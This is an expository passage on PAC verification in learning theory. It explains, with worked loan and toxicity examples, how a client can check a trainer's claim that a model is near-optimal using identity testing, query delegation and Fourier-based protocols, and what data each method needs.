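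Suppose the bank draws 300 applications. About 60 of them fall in the named regions. These form 1,770 pairs, and in about nine pairs both applicants come from the same district. If Snoogle's list is right, the two applicants in such a pair are as likely to be in different regions as in the same one. If the list is a lie, they are always in the same region. The bank would then see nine matches out of nine and reject, because an honest list would produce that result about once in 500 times.

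It has detected the lie with an average of 1.5 applications per district, far too few to estimate any single weight. With 20,000 districts, 3,000 applications would again give about nine pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so a hundred times as many districts require only ten times as much data.

### Identity testing

The general tool is identity testing. A tester gets a complete list of claimed probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for $n$ outcomes and samples from an unknown distribution $p$. It must accept if $p$ matches the list and reject if the total variation distance between them is more than $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) gives an efficient tester that achieves this bound.

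To use such a tester, the bank sorts each application into one of $2d+1$ bins: the $d$ left regions, the $d$ right regions and everything else. The claimed weights form the list. The total error of the certificate, added up over all the regions, is at most twice the total variation distance between the list and the truth, so a list that passes can't be far wrong. The whole protocol has three steps:

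1. Snoogle learns a model $h$, builds a certificate with floor $\tilde\ell$ and sends both.
2. The bank measures the loss of $h$ on fresh applications and rejects unless it is confident that $L_D(h) \leq 2\tilde\ell + \varepsilon/2$.
3. The bank runs the identity test and rejects unless it is confident that the certificate's total error is at most $\varepsilon/4$.

If both checks succeed, every model in the class has a loss of at least $\tilde\ell - \varepsilon/4$, and therefore

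$$L_D(h) \leq 2\tilde\ell + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \leq 2\left(L_D(H) + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = 2L_D(H) + \varepsilon.$$

The number of examples the client needs depends heavily on the choice of tester. Goldwasser and colleagues used one from 2001 that requires on the order of $\sqrt{d}\log d/\varepsilon^6$ examples, while learning requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$. For fixed $\varepsilon$, testing needs fewer examples once $d$ is large enough, but with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and constant factors ignored, $d$ must exceed about 24 trillion. They expect that a better tester would reduce the $\varepsilon^6$ to $\varepsilon^2$.

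The 2001 tester may also reject honest trainers. Snoogle estimates the weights from its own data, so its list is always slightly off, and the tester is only guaranteed to accept lists that are almost perfect. For 401 bins and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the allowed distance is less than three parts in 100 million. To be that precise, Snoogle needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $d^3$, many more than it needs to train the model.

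Other testers are more forgiving. The one in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) accepts whenever

$$\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i} \leq \frac{\varepsilon^2}{10},$$

and still uses only on the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ samples. It measures $\varepsilon$ as the sum of the absolute errors, which is twice the total variation distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a list in which every weight is off by 3% passes.

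Since the certificate is a single message that doesn't depend on any question from the bank, Snoogle could publish it for other banks to check against their own applicants. Ngo and Kim build such certificates for a broad family of learning algorithms. They point out that ordinary soundness already protects each user. Soundness holds against every dishonest trainer, and for a bank with different applicants, a trainer who honestly certified the wrong population counts as one. Completeness gives that bank no assurance, so it may have to reject an honest certificate.

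### Certifying the whole distribution

The factor of two comes from the pairs of regions, and a longer certificate avoids it. In the 2026 lecture, Shafer sketches a protocol in which the trainer sends a coarse description of the entire distribution, divided into $k$ cells, where $k$ is on the order of $d/\varepsilon$. For the loan rules, Snoogle would cut the income scales into short segments and state how many applicants in each segment repay and how many default. The bank runs an identity test on the description, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ examples. If the description passes, the bank can use it to compute the loss of any rule. The only uncertainty is about applicants who share a segment with one of the $d$ thresholds, and there are few of them if the segments are short enough.

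The client can rely on a description of the distribution to find the best model even if the description is wrong about details that affect no model's loss. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) replaces total variation distance with a distance that measures only differences detectable by the class. For verification, this is the largest difference between any model's loss under the claimed distribution and its loss under the true one. The result concerns only the client's data. The paper lets the honest trainer start from a full description of the distribution and does not consider the resources the trainer needs.

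Bun and colleagues also prove a partial converse, which suggests that identity testing is more than a convenient trick here. Suppose somebody has a verification protocol and wants to know whether the labels in some data source are coin flips. They play the trainer themselves, using made-up examples with coin-flip labels, and let the client's procedure draw from the real source. If the real labels are coin flips too, this trainer is honest, and the client accepts a model with a loss near 0.5. If some model in the class does clearly better than 0.5 on the real source, soundness means the client must either reject or output a model that also does clearly better. The tester can therefore distinguish the two cases by the outcome. If the client needed very little data, so would this tester, so known lower bounds on the data testers need also apply to clients.

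The converse requires completeness only for one input distribution fixed in advance, but it requires soundness for all distributions.

### Is the saving real?

One could object to the comparison between $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ because the multi-threshold protocol only guarantees a loss within twice the best, whereas learning with $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples guarantees a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Perhaps $\sqrt{d}$ examples are also enough to learn a model whose loss is within twice the best. Or perhaps the client could estimate $L_D(H)$ from a small sample without help, which would make the certificate unnecessary.

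Goldwasser and colleagues rule out both possibilities with one construction. Each district has only two income levels, and everyone at the lower level repays while everyone at the higher level defaults. The defaulters make up half the population and are spread evenly, with a weight of $1/(2d)$ in every district. The repayers make up the other half but live in only some districts, with a weight of at least $1/(2d)$ in each of those.

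In a district with both groups, any threshold must get one group wrong, and the cheapest mistake costs $1/(2d)$. In a district without repayers, refusing everyone costs nothing. So the best loss in the class is

$$L_D(H) = \frac{\text{number of districts with repayers}}{2d}.$$

With 1,000 districts, the best loss is 0.15 if repayers live in 300 of them and 0.35 if they live in 700. Anyone who can tell these cases apart can estimate how many different districts occur in a population, including those missing from the sample. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved in 2010 that such an estimate takes on the order of $d/\log d$ samples for $d$ districts. Estimating the best loss without a trainer therefore takes nearly as many samples as learning.

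The same population also resolves the objection about the factor of two. Suppose a learner always finds a model with a loss of at most $2L_D(H) + 1/32$, where $L_D(H)$ is the best loss. Its model then has a loss of at most about 0.28 if the best loss is at most 1/8, and at least 0.375 if the best loss is at least 3/8. A fixed number of fresh examples is enough to tell these cases apart. The learner could therefore be used to estimate the best loss, so it too needs on the order of $d/\log d$ examples.

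Settling for twice the best can therefore reduce the dependence on $d$ by at most a logarithmic factor. The drop to about $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the trainer, who in this example tells the client which districts have repayers. Checking such a list takes much less data than compiling it. In general, the client can't use much less data than this, because *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, by Mutreja and Shafer, proves that verifying any class of VC dimension $d$ takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ random examples.

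### Why a proof of correct computation is not enough

Cryptographers have general methods for proving that a computer ran a given program on a given input. But such a proof would still be valid if the classifier were poor because of skewed data or a local minimum, the two pitfalls described earlier.

The bank could close this gap by supplying the training data and demanding proof that the classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes on that data. But it would then need as much data as it would to train a classifier itself, so it would save only computing power.

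With a certificate of loss, by contrast, the bank only checks whether its own sample supports Snoogle's claims. Snoogle may find the model and the two regions by any method, including guesswork. The drawback is that somebody has to invent a suitable kind of certificate for each class, whereas general proofs of computation apply to any program. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that these narrower methods will be more efficient. They noted in 2020 that the general methods were still too slow for intensive machine learning.

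### Checking scientific studies

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose PAC verification as a cheaper way to check published research. They acknowledge an objection: a replication usually tests whether one stated hypothesis predicts as well as reported, and an ordinary test on fresh data can settle that without a proof about a whole class of hypotheses.

They reply that many studies do make claims about a class of explanations. Suppose a study finds that accordion players get a certain cancer more often. Accordion players may also be older, and older people get more cancer. A careful study therefore controls for age and other factors, and in effect claims that no explanation built from those factors predicts the disease much better than its own. When many factors can interact, the class of rival explanations is large, and a proof could let a replication team use much less data. Regression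 studies, which look for the best formula of a certain type, make the same sort of claim.

Another of their examples is a negative result, such as "no genetic variant on this chromosome is associated with the disease". They translate it into the claim that no rule of the form "predict disease if the person has variant $i$" does better than always giving the same answer. This translation misses many associations. If a variant raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 20%, most carriers stay healthy, so "predict no disease" remains the best rule and the association goes unnoticed. Sampling equal numbers of patients and healthy people would fix this particular problem.

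A proof can also save less data in this example. With a million variants, Hoeffding's inequality implies that testing all the rules on one sample takes less than five times as many examples as testing a single rule, so a proof can't reduce the number of examples by more than that factor.

The proposal still has no worked-out protocol for any of these kinds of study. Goldwasser and colleagues say it can't address most causes of failed replications, such as the incentives researchers face, but they argue that even slightly cheaper checks would be worth having.

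## Letting the trainer answer questions the client cannot

When Snoogle certifies its loan classifier, it has more data than the bank, but of the same kind. Suppose instead that a chemistry company offers to help a client get a toxicity classifier. The company can test any molecule for toxicity, so it can make queries as well. The client has a catalogue of millions of molecules but test results for only a few hundred, picked at random.

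The client could send the trainer a list of molecules, collect the labels and train a classifier itself, but the trainer might make the labels up. To address this, Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, have the client slip in some molecules whose results it already knows. They call the method query delegation.

### Query delegation

The protocol has three steps:

1. The client draws some labelled and many unlabelled molecules at random, shuffles them together and sends the list without any labels.
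2. The trainer tests every molecule and returns the labels.
3. The client rejects if any returned label contradicts a result it already had. Otherwise it picks the model in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the returned labels.

The client needs $k = 4\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ known results, which is 296 for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. This number doesn't depend on the class, but the size of the whole list must grow with the VC dimension $d$ because the client learns from it. For $d = 200$, the list has about 1.3 million molecules, leaving out a constant factor as before.

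If $t$ of the $m$ returned labels are false, the chance that the client has a known result for none of them is at most $(1 - t/m)^k$. With $m$ = 1.3 million and $k$ = 296:

| False labels | Share of the list | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008% | 98% |
| 1,300 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 4,400 | 0.34% | 37% |
| 16,250 | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 1 in 110,000 |

A trainer can give a few false labels without being caught, but the protocol is still sound because those labels do little damage to a learner that only counts mistakes. If at most 1.25% of the labels are false, they shift any model's measured loss by at most 1.25 percentage points. Random sampling can shift it by another 1.25 points. The client compares two measured losses, one for the model it picked and one for the best model in the class, so the total error is at most 5 points, which is the $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the client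 asked for.

That guarantee is about average loss, so it has the same weakness as a test on fresh data. Suppose one chemical group occurs in 0.1% of the catalogue, and the trainer reports every molecule containing it as safe. Even if all of them are toxic, this takes only about 1,300 false labels, and the trainer goes undetected three times out of four. The client may then train a classifier that is wrong about the whole group.

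The trainer also must not be able to tell which molecules the client already has results for. If those few hundred molecules were all famous drugs, the trainer could answer honestly about them and invent the rest.

Goldwasser and colleagues give two variations. The first shortens the client's message. For each known example, the client sends a starting string and a seed, which the trainer expands with a pseudorandom generator into about 4,400 inputs. The known example is at a random position among them. The message contains no information about that position, so breaking the generator would not help the trainer find it. The second variation needs no message from the client. The trainer labels a public random list once and publishes the labels, and anyone who can obtain labels for a few hundred inputs of their choice can check the published ones.

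Query delegation reduces the number of labels the client needs but not its computing time, since the client still does the training. This is a serious problem for classes where nobody knows how to find a good model in reasonable time from random examples, however many there are. For one large family of these classes, the trainer can also help the client find one.

### Fourier coefficients

Each input is a string of $n$ bits that records which of $n$ yes-or-no features a molecule has. The label is +1 for "safe" and −1 for "toxic". The building blocks are parities. For a set $T$ of features, the parity $\chi_T(x)$ is +1 if an even number of the features in $T$ are present and −1 if an odd number are.

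Suppose a molecule has three possible features and is toxic exactly when at least two of them are present. There are eight possible molecules and eight parities. The Fourier coefficient $\hat f(T)$ is the share of inputs on which the parity on $T$ agrees with the true labels $f$, minus the share on which it disagrees.

| Features in the parity | Agrees with the true label on | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
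| None | 4 of 8 molecules | 0 |
| Any single feature | 6 of 8 | 1/2 |
| Any two features | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| All three | 2 of 8 | −1/2 |

The coefficients determine the function completely:

$$f = \tfrac12\chi_{\{1\}} + \tfrac12\chi_{\{2\}} + \tfrac12\chi_{\{3\}} - \tfrac12\chi_{\{1,2,3\}}.$$

For a molecule with features 1 and 2 but not 3, this gives $\tfrac12(-1-1+1-1) = -1$, which is "toxic", as it should be.

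For any function with labels ±1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 (Parseval's identity). In this example, there are four squares of 1/4 each. A coefficient of size 0.2 or more has a square of at least 0.04, so there can be at most 25 of that size, even when $n = 100$ and there are about $10^{30}$ coefficients in total.

A function is $t$-sparse if at most $t$ of its coefficients are non-zero. A decision tree that tests three features of each molecule has at most 64 non-zero coefficients, no matter how many features are available. Goldwasser and colleagues also include logical formulas with small clauses and circuits of bounded depth in this broad family.

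### Why random examples are not enough

The client can easily estimate one coefficient by averaging $y \cdot \chi_T(x)$ over random labelled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 examples give the coefficient to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But it is hard to know which of the $2^n$ sets to look at.

Suppose the labels follow a single parity, except that 10% of them are wrong. If every label were correct, the client could find the parity by solving linear equations from little more than $n$ examples, where $n$ is the number of features. But even a few wrong equations ruin the solution, and with 1,000 features, the chance that 1,000 examples are all labeled correctly is about $10^{-46}$.

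This is the problem of learning parity with noise. Trying all $2^n$ parities solves it, and faster algorithms exist, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time. Cryptographers first relied on its hardness in the early 1990s, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), and now commonly assume it. The main evidence is that attempts to solve the problem have failed. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta et al., 2026) calls it a central open question whether the hardness of random instances follows from the hardness of the worst ones.

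In the agnostic setting the errors don't have to be random, but this makes less difference than one might expect when the inputs are uniform. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) explains that known algorithms turn the problem with adversarially placed errors into the one with random errors, which an algorithm from 2003 solves in subexponential time.

### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

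Queries make the search feasible. Flipping a feature changes a parity's sign exactly when the parity includes that feature. So if the labels followed a parity perfectly, two queries would show whether it includes a given feature, one for a molecule and one for the same molecule with that feature flipped.

This fails for weaker patterns. If the parity agrees with the labels on only 60% of inputs (a coefficient of 0.2), the two labels can give the wrong answer up to 80% of the time. Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm avoids this problem by relying on only one label per comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues turned it into a protocol in which the client runs the search and the trainer supplies the labels.

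Write $\oplus$ for adding two bit strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. For $n = 100$ features and coefficients of size $\tau = 0.2$ or more, which I will call heavy, one round goes as follows:

1. The client draws 22 labelled examples, secretly picks one of the 100 features and flips it in each example. Adding the 22 flipped strings together in every possible combination gives a set $H$ of $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, strings.
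2. The client sends the trainer 22 random members of $H$ that generate the same set.
3. The trainer flips each of the 100 features in turn in every member of $H$ and returns the labels of all the resulting strings. This makes 100 batches of 4.2 million labels.
4. Flipping the secret feature a second time restores the client's original examples, so all 22 of them are in one of the batches. The client rejects if any of their labels is wrong.
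5. The client searches the returned labels for heavy coefficients.

For the search, the client guesses the values of an unknown parity on the 22 generating strings. There are only $2^{22}$ possible guesses, so it tries them all. The parity of a sum is the product of the parities, so each guess fixes the parity's value on every string in $H$. Under the right guess, the client can take any $x$ in $H$ and compare the parity's value at $x$ with the trainer's label for $x$ with feature $i$ flipped. Whenever the label agrees with the parity, which happens about 60% of the time, the comparison correctly shows whether feature $i$ belongs to the set. A majority vote over all of $H$ settles the matter, and the client does this for each feature. (For a coefficient of −0.2 the vote gives the opposite answer for every feature, so the client lists both the resulting set and its complement.)

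Wrong guesses add useless sets to the list, but they do no harm because the client can estimate any coefficient itself. The danger is that a dishonest trainer could make the client miss a heavy coefficient.

To do that, the trainer has to spoil a majority vote. If it lies about at most 5% of the labels in every batch, at least about 55% of the comparisons are still correct, and the round lists all the heavy sets with probability at least 1/2. If it lies about more than 5% of some batch, that batch has a 1 in 100 chance of containing the client's examples. The trainer can't tell which batch this is, because $H$ looks like a random set whichever feature the client picked. If it does contain them, checking any one of the 22 known labels exposes a lie with probability above 5%. The client therefore catches the trainer with probability at least 1 in 2,000 per round, and the true chance is higher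 because this counts only one of the 22 labels.

The client makes up for these low odds by running many rounds, 8,649 for $\delta = 0.05$, and combining the lists. The rounds can all run in parallel. A trainer who lies heavily in all but four rounds escapes detection with probability at most about 1.3%. If the trainer avoids lying heavily in five or more rounds, the client has five chances to find the heavy sets, and all five fail with probability at most 1/32.

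In total, the client uses about 190,000 labelled examples. The trainer has to supply 3.6 trillion labels, a number that grows polynomially in $n$ and $1/\tau$ but is far more than any laboratory could produce. At these settings, the protocol is practical only for a trainer who can compute labels quickly, perhaps by simulation.

### The client builds the model itself

The trainer never delivers a model in this protocol. Kushilevitz and Mansour showed in 1993 how to learn a sparse function from random examples once the important sets are known, and the client follows their method. It estimates the coefficient of each listed set from its own data and outputs

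$$h = \sum_{T \in L} \alpha_T\, \chi_T,$$

where $L$ is the list and $\alpha_T$ is the estimate for the set $T$.

With the numbers above, the list from the search can contain up to 73 billion sets, but a single sample of about 23,000 examples is enough to estimate all their coefficients to within 0.05. If the client drops every set whose estimate is below 0.15 in absolute value, all the heavy sets stay and, by Parseval's identity, at most 100 sets remain.

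The output $h$ is a number rather than a label, and Goldwasser and colleagues measure its loss as the average squared difference from the true label. By Parseval's identity again, this loss is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Compared with the best $t$-sparse function, $h$ can lose at most $\tau^2$ for each of the $t$ coefficients it leaves out and $\lambda^2$ for each one it estimates with an error of up to $\lambda$. The excess loss is therefore at most

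$$t\tau^2 + |L|\lambda^2.$$

With $t = 1$, $\tau = 0.2$, 100 remaining sets and $\lambda = 0.01$, this is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The final estimates take about 166,000 examples. There is no factor of two here, unlike in the certificates for thresholds. (Work from 2024 on defending against backdoors uses the same algorithms to rebuild a suspect model.)

### Making the sample independent of the input length

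The client's sample in this protocol grows with the number of features $n$, partly because the client has to guess which batch the trainer will tamper with. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence on $n$. The client in its protocol needs a number of random examples polynomial in $1/\tau$.

The client first learns how large the heavy coefficients are, but not which sets they belong to. It uses random linear functions to sort all $2^n$ sets into a modest number of cells, so that with high probability no cell contains two sets with heavy coefficients. It then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each cell by averaging products of four labels.

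Fourth powers give a better estimate of a cell's largest coefficient than squares do, because small coefficients make up a much smaller share of the sum. Suppose a cell contains one coefficient of 0.5 and 2,000 of size 0.01. The squares add up to 0.45, whose square root is 0.67. The fourth powers add up to 0.06252, whose fourth root is 0.50004.

The trainer then names the heavy sets. The client works out which cell each set belongs to, estimates the set's coefficient, and rejects if the estimate is clearly below the largest coefficient in that cell. The number of queries grows with $n$ for the trainer, who must find the sets, but not for the client, who only checks them.

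The client still needs labels for points of its own choosing, so it again hides a known example among the questions. Because each question, taken alone, is a uniformly random string, the client can put a random labelled example in a random place and generate the other questions to fit around it. If there are $Q$ questions, a trainer who lies about one of them escapes detection with probability $1 - 1/Q$. For $Q = 1{,}000$ that is 99.9%, but over 3,000 repetitions it falls to 5%. According to Gur and colleagues, the whole procedure uses on the order of $Q^2$ random examples.

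They apply the same technique to juntas, which are functions that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ features. Finding the best junta by brute force means searching through the possible sets of features, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five out of 1,000. The client avoids this search by estimating how closely the best $k$-junta fits the labels, without identifying its features, and checking that the trainer's proposal does about as well. This takes $2^k \cdot \mathrm{poly}(k/\varepsilon)$ examples, regardless of $n$. The saving in data is modest, though, because the trainer needs only on the order of $k2^k\log n/\varepsilon^2$ random examples.

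The result for circuits covers a much richer class, consisting of circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built from AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. No efficient method for learning these circuits from random examples is known, even when some circuit fits the labels perfectly. With a trainer's help, a client can learn them in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The guarantee is loose, because the model's loss may exceed the best circuit's by a factor polynomial in $\log n$. If that factor is 100, the guarantee is useful only when the best circuit is wrong on well under 1% of inputs.

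All these protocols keep the honest trainer's work within stated limits. If the trainer is allowed unlimited computing power, a general protocol based on verified computation works for every class, as the next section explains.

### Quantum trainers

A trainer might also have a quantum computer and quantum data, which can reveal heavy coefficients directly, even those of a noisy parity. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning*, Caro, Hinsche and colleagues (2023) ask how a client with an ordinary computer and ordinary random examples could check the result. In their main protocol, the trainer lists every coefficient that isn't negligible, and the client estimates the sum of the squares of the listed coefficients. The client must know in advance roughly what the total should be. If it expects between 0.60 and 0.64 and the list accounts for only 0.35, the trainer has left something out.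 This is a strong requirement, but even with this knowledge, the client would find the learning problem hard to solve alone, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. For parities, the result is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, but for sparse functions the guarantee allows twice the best loss. The protocol also needs a new kind of quantum training data, which the paper proposes. Caro and colleagues prove that such data barely reduces the number of examples needed when the input distribution can be anything.

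### Uniform inputs and structured classes

The Fourier protocols, and the junta and circuit protocols built on similar ideas, assume that every string of $n$ bits is equally likely as an input. This assumption fails for real molecules, because their features are correlated and most combinations of features don't describe any molecule.

This matters for soundness as well as for accuracy. The client's known examples are hidden among the questions only because a random string with one bit flipped is still a random string. If the examples were real molecules and the other questions were arbitrary combinations of their features, the trainer could pick out the real ones, answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. An honest trainer would also be unable to answer questions about combinations that match no real molecule, because it would have nothing to test.

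Query delegation avoids this problem because all its questions come from the client's own catalogue. But it assumes that each input has one correct label, which holds for a reliable toxicity test but not for loan applications. It also leaves the client to find the model with the fewest mistakes. For neural networks, no known efficient method is guaranteed to do this, even with perfect labels.

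## How much data verification saves

A proof of near-optimality is worth asking for only if checking it takes much less data than training a model would. Mutreja and Shafer showed that, for every class of VC dimension $d$, checking requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ random labelled examples. Since learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$, a proof can reduce the data needed by at most a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Before this result, it seemed possible that checking needed only about $\log d$ examples for some classes.

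### Where the limit comes from

The proof compares two populations, each consisting of $d$ equally likely inputs that the class shatters. In the coin-flip population, every label is a fair coin flip, so every model has a loss of 0.5. In the biased population, each label agrees with a secret, randomly chosen labelling with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is 70% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Because the class shatters the inputs, one of its models matches the secret labelling exactly and has a loss of 0.3.

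The link between verification and testing described earlier applies here. If the labels are coin flips, the client must accept a model with a loss of 0.5. If they are biased, the client must either reject or end up with a model with a loss of at most 0.4. If the trainer behaves the same way in both cases, only the client's own examples can reveal the bias.

To tell coin-flip labels from biased ones, the client has to draw the same input twice. A single label for an input doesn't help, because the secret labelling is as likely to assign that input 1 as 0. Two labels for the same input match 50% of the time if they are coin flips and $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time if they are biased. If $d$ is a million, 10,000 examples contain about 50 such pairs. On average, 25 of them match in the coin-flip population and 29 in the biased one, but chance typically moves the count by three or four. With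 100,000 examples there are about 5,000 pairs, and the difference between 2,500 and 2,900 matches is unmistakable.

In general, $m$ examples contain about $m^2/(2d)$ pairs, and the client needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ pairs to notice the bias, so $m$ must be on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$. Liam Paninski's 2008 theorem implies that no test improves on this by more than a constant factor.

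Query delegation needs only a few hundred known labels. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the method assumes that each input has one correct label, which rules out both of these populations, and it uses a large supply of unlabelled inputs.

### A class that reaches the limit

A union of intervals is a rule such as "approve if income is between 20,000 and 30,000 or above 50,000". With $d$ intervals allowed, the class includes the multi-thresholds from the loan example. Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for this class needs on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples, and its guarantee has no factor of two.

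In the protocol from Shafer's lecture, the client runs an identity test on a coarse description of the whole population. With $12d/\varepsilon$ segments of equal weight, a rule's endpoints lie in at most $2d$ segments, which together hold at most $\varepsilon/6$ of the population.

In 2026 Bun and colleagues reduced the number of examples the client needs to the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound. Their method tests only for differences that a union of intervals could detect. A tester from 2015 already did this for unlabelled data, and Bun and colleagues showed how to extend such testers to labelled data using roughly twice as many examples.

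For $d$ = 1,000,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, learning takes $10^8$ examples, while any verification protocol takes at least $10^5$. The 2023 protocol for intervals takes about $3 \times 10^5$ and the 2026 one about $10^5$. Measuring one model's loss to within 0.1 takes only about 200 examples, so the client uses most of its data to rule out a better model.

A bank that sets a separate income threshold for every combination of postal district, occupation and age band could easily have a million thresholds. If it is large, such a bank may have 100,000 past loans with known outcomes, but it is unlikely to have 100 million, so it should ask for a proof. With only 200 thresholds, the saving is at most a factor of about 14, and constant factors could cancel it, so the bank might as well train its own classifier.

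The trainer must also produce the proof, which can be the bigger obstacle. In the 2023 protocol, the honest trainer uses on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^4$ examples, or about $10^{17}$ in the case above, because the tester is only guaranteed to accept nearly perfect descriptions. A more tolerant tester, like the 2016 one described earlier, should reduce this to about $d/\varepsilon^3$, or $10^9$, which is still ten times what learning takes. Bun and colleagues, whose analysis ignores the trainer's costs, suspect that efficient versions of their protocols exist.

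### A class where a proof saves almost nothing

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed classes for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. They did this by hiding the good model where repeated inputs can't reveal it.

Suppose there are a very large number $n$ of possible inputs, and all the true labels are 1. Each model in the class answers 1 on half of the inputs, and any two models both answer 1 on at most $3n/8$ inputs. If the population is spread evenly over all $n$ inputs, every model has a loss of 0.5. If it is instead spread evenly over only the half where one secret model answers 1, that model has a loss of zero, and every other model has a loss of at least 0.25 because it answers 1 on at most $3n/8$ of those $n/2$ inputs.

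A dishonest trainer who faces the second kind of population can again pretend it is the first. There are so many possible inputs that the client's examples almost never repeat, so counting pairs doesn't help. The client can discard every model that answers 0 on one of its examples, and each example eliminates about half of the remaining models. But if the class has many more than $2^t$ models, many of them survive $t$ examples, and the client can't tell the secret one from the rest. An honest trainer could name the secret model, and the client could confirm its loss with a handful of examples, but it is hard for the client to check a claim that no such model exists.

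This bound applies only to clients who must choose a model from the class. A client who may use any rule can predict 1 for every input and make no mistakes. Mutreja and Shafer still think that every client probably needs about $d$ examples for some classes. If so, two classes with the same VC dimension could differ greatly in how much data verification requires, and we would need another measure of richness to explain the difference, which nobody has found yet.

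### Between the two extremes

Bun and colleagues also gave the first protocol for unions of $k$ disjoint rectangles, or boxes in higher dimensions, such as a rule that approves loans for certain combinations of age and income ranges. For a fixed number of dimensions, the client's sample grows as $k^{6/7}$ times logarithmic factors, so in principle it grows more slowly than the sample needed for learning.

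In practice the protocol saves no data. For a million rectangles, $k^{6/7}$ is only about seven times smaller than $k$, and the logarithmic factors more than cancel this. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is far worse, since in two dimensions the stated bound on the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is around a thousand, up to a constant factor. It may be possible to improve the protocol, because it uses a tester for a harder problem, in which the tester has only samples from two unknown distributions.

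The new lower bound depends on the distribution of the inputs, which the VC dimension ignores. It uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model fits $m$ random inputs labelled by coin flips. This is the model's share of agreements with the labels minus its share of disagreements, averaged over the random inputs and labels. If the complexity is above $4\varepsilon$ for some $m$ that is at least a constant times $1/\varepsilon^4$, the client needs on the order of $\sqrt m$ examples. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.4, which means that the best model gets 70% of the coin flips right on average.

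Suppose a class has thresholds for a million districts, but all of a bank's applicants live in 1,000 of them. With 100 applicants per district, no choice of thresholds matches coin flips nearly as well as $d$ = 1,000,000 would suggest, so the bound for this bank is far lower. The bound follows from the partial converse, so it requires the same conditions on completeness and soundness.

### A protocol for every class

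A bank could supply the training data and demand proof that the classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes on it. Gur and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol that works for any finite class.

The trainer runs every model in the class on all the client's examples, compares the scores and proves that its own model is nearly the best on this sample. The client doesn't have to search for a good model, and its work grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, but it still needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

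A variant that adds query delegation reduces the number of labelled examples the client needs to about 300 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, but the client still has to collect about $d/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. This could suit a client with millions of unlabelled medical scans and very little of a radiologist's time to label them.

The honest trainer's work grows with the number of models in the class. If each model takes 1,000 bits to describe, the class can contain about $10^{301}$ models. Gur and colleagues present the protocol as evidence that PAC verification becomes trivial unless the honest trainer has to be efficient.

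The table compares these results for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, without constant factors.

| Task | Examples the client needs | $d = 10^6$ | $d = 10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without help | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Verifying any class, lower bound | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^5$ | $10^8$ |
| Unions of intervals, Mutreja and Shafer | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | $3\times10^5$ | $3\times10^8$ |
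| Unions of intervals, Bun and colleagues | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^5$ | $10^8$ |
| Hard class, lower bound | $d/\log d$ | $7\times10^4$ | $4\times10^{10}$ |
| Any finite class, Gur and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^2$, few of them labelled | $10^8$ | $10^{14}$ |

The bound for the hard class has no factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so at $d = 10^6$ it is slightly weaker than the general bound. The difference between the classes appears only at larger $d$.

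### Competing with an algorithm instead of a class

Many popular training methods come with no guarantee of finding the best model in a class, so a client might settle for a model about as good as a particular algorithm would have produced. Mutreja and Shafer define "about as good" as having a loss of at most the algorithm's expected loss plus $\varepsilon$. They use the expected loss because the result of any single run depends on random data that the client never sees.

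The protocol covers statistical query algorithms, which use the population only through estimates of what share of it has some property. Each estimate may be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$. The client runs the algorithm itself. For each batch of queries, it works out how the queries divide the population into cells, and the trainer supplies the share of the population in each cell. The client checks these shares with an identity test on its own sample, then uses them to answer the queries and continues the run. Because a single run can turn out worse than average, the client repeats the whole process (351 times for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$) and keeps the model that does best on fresh data.

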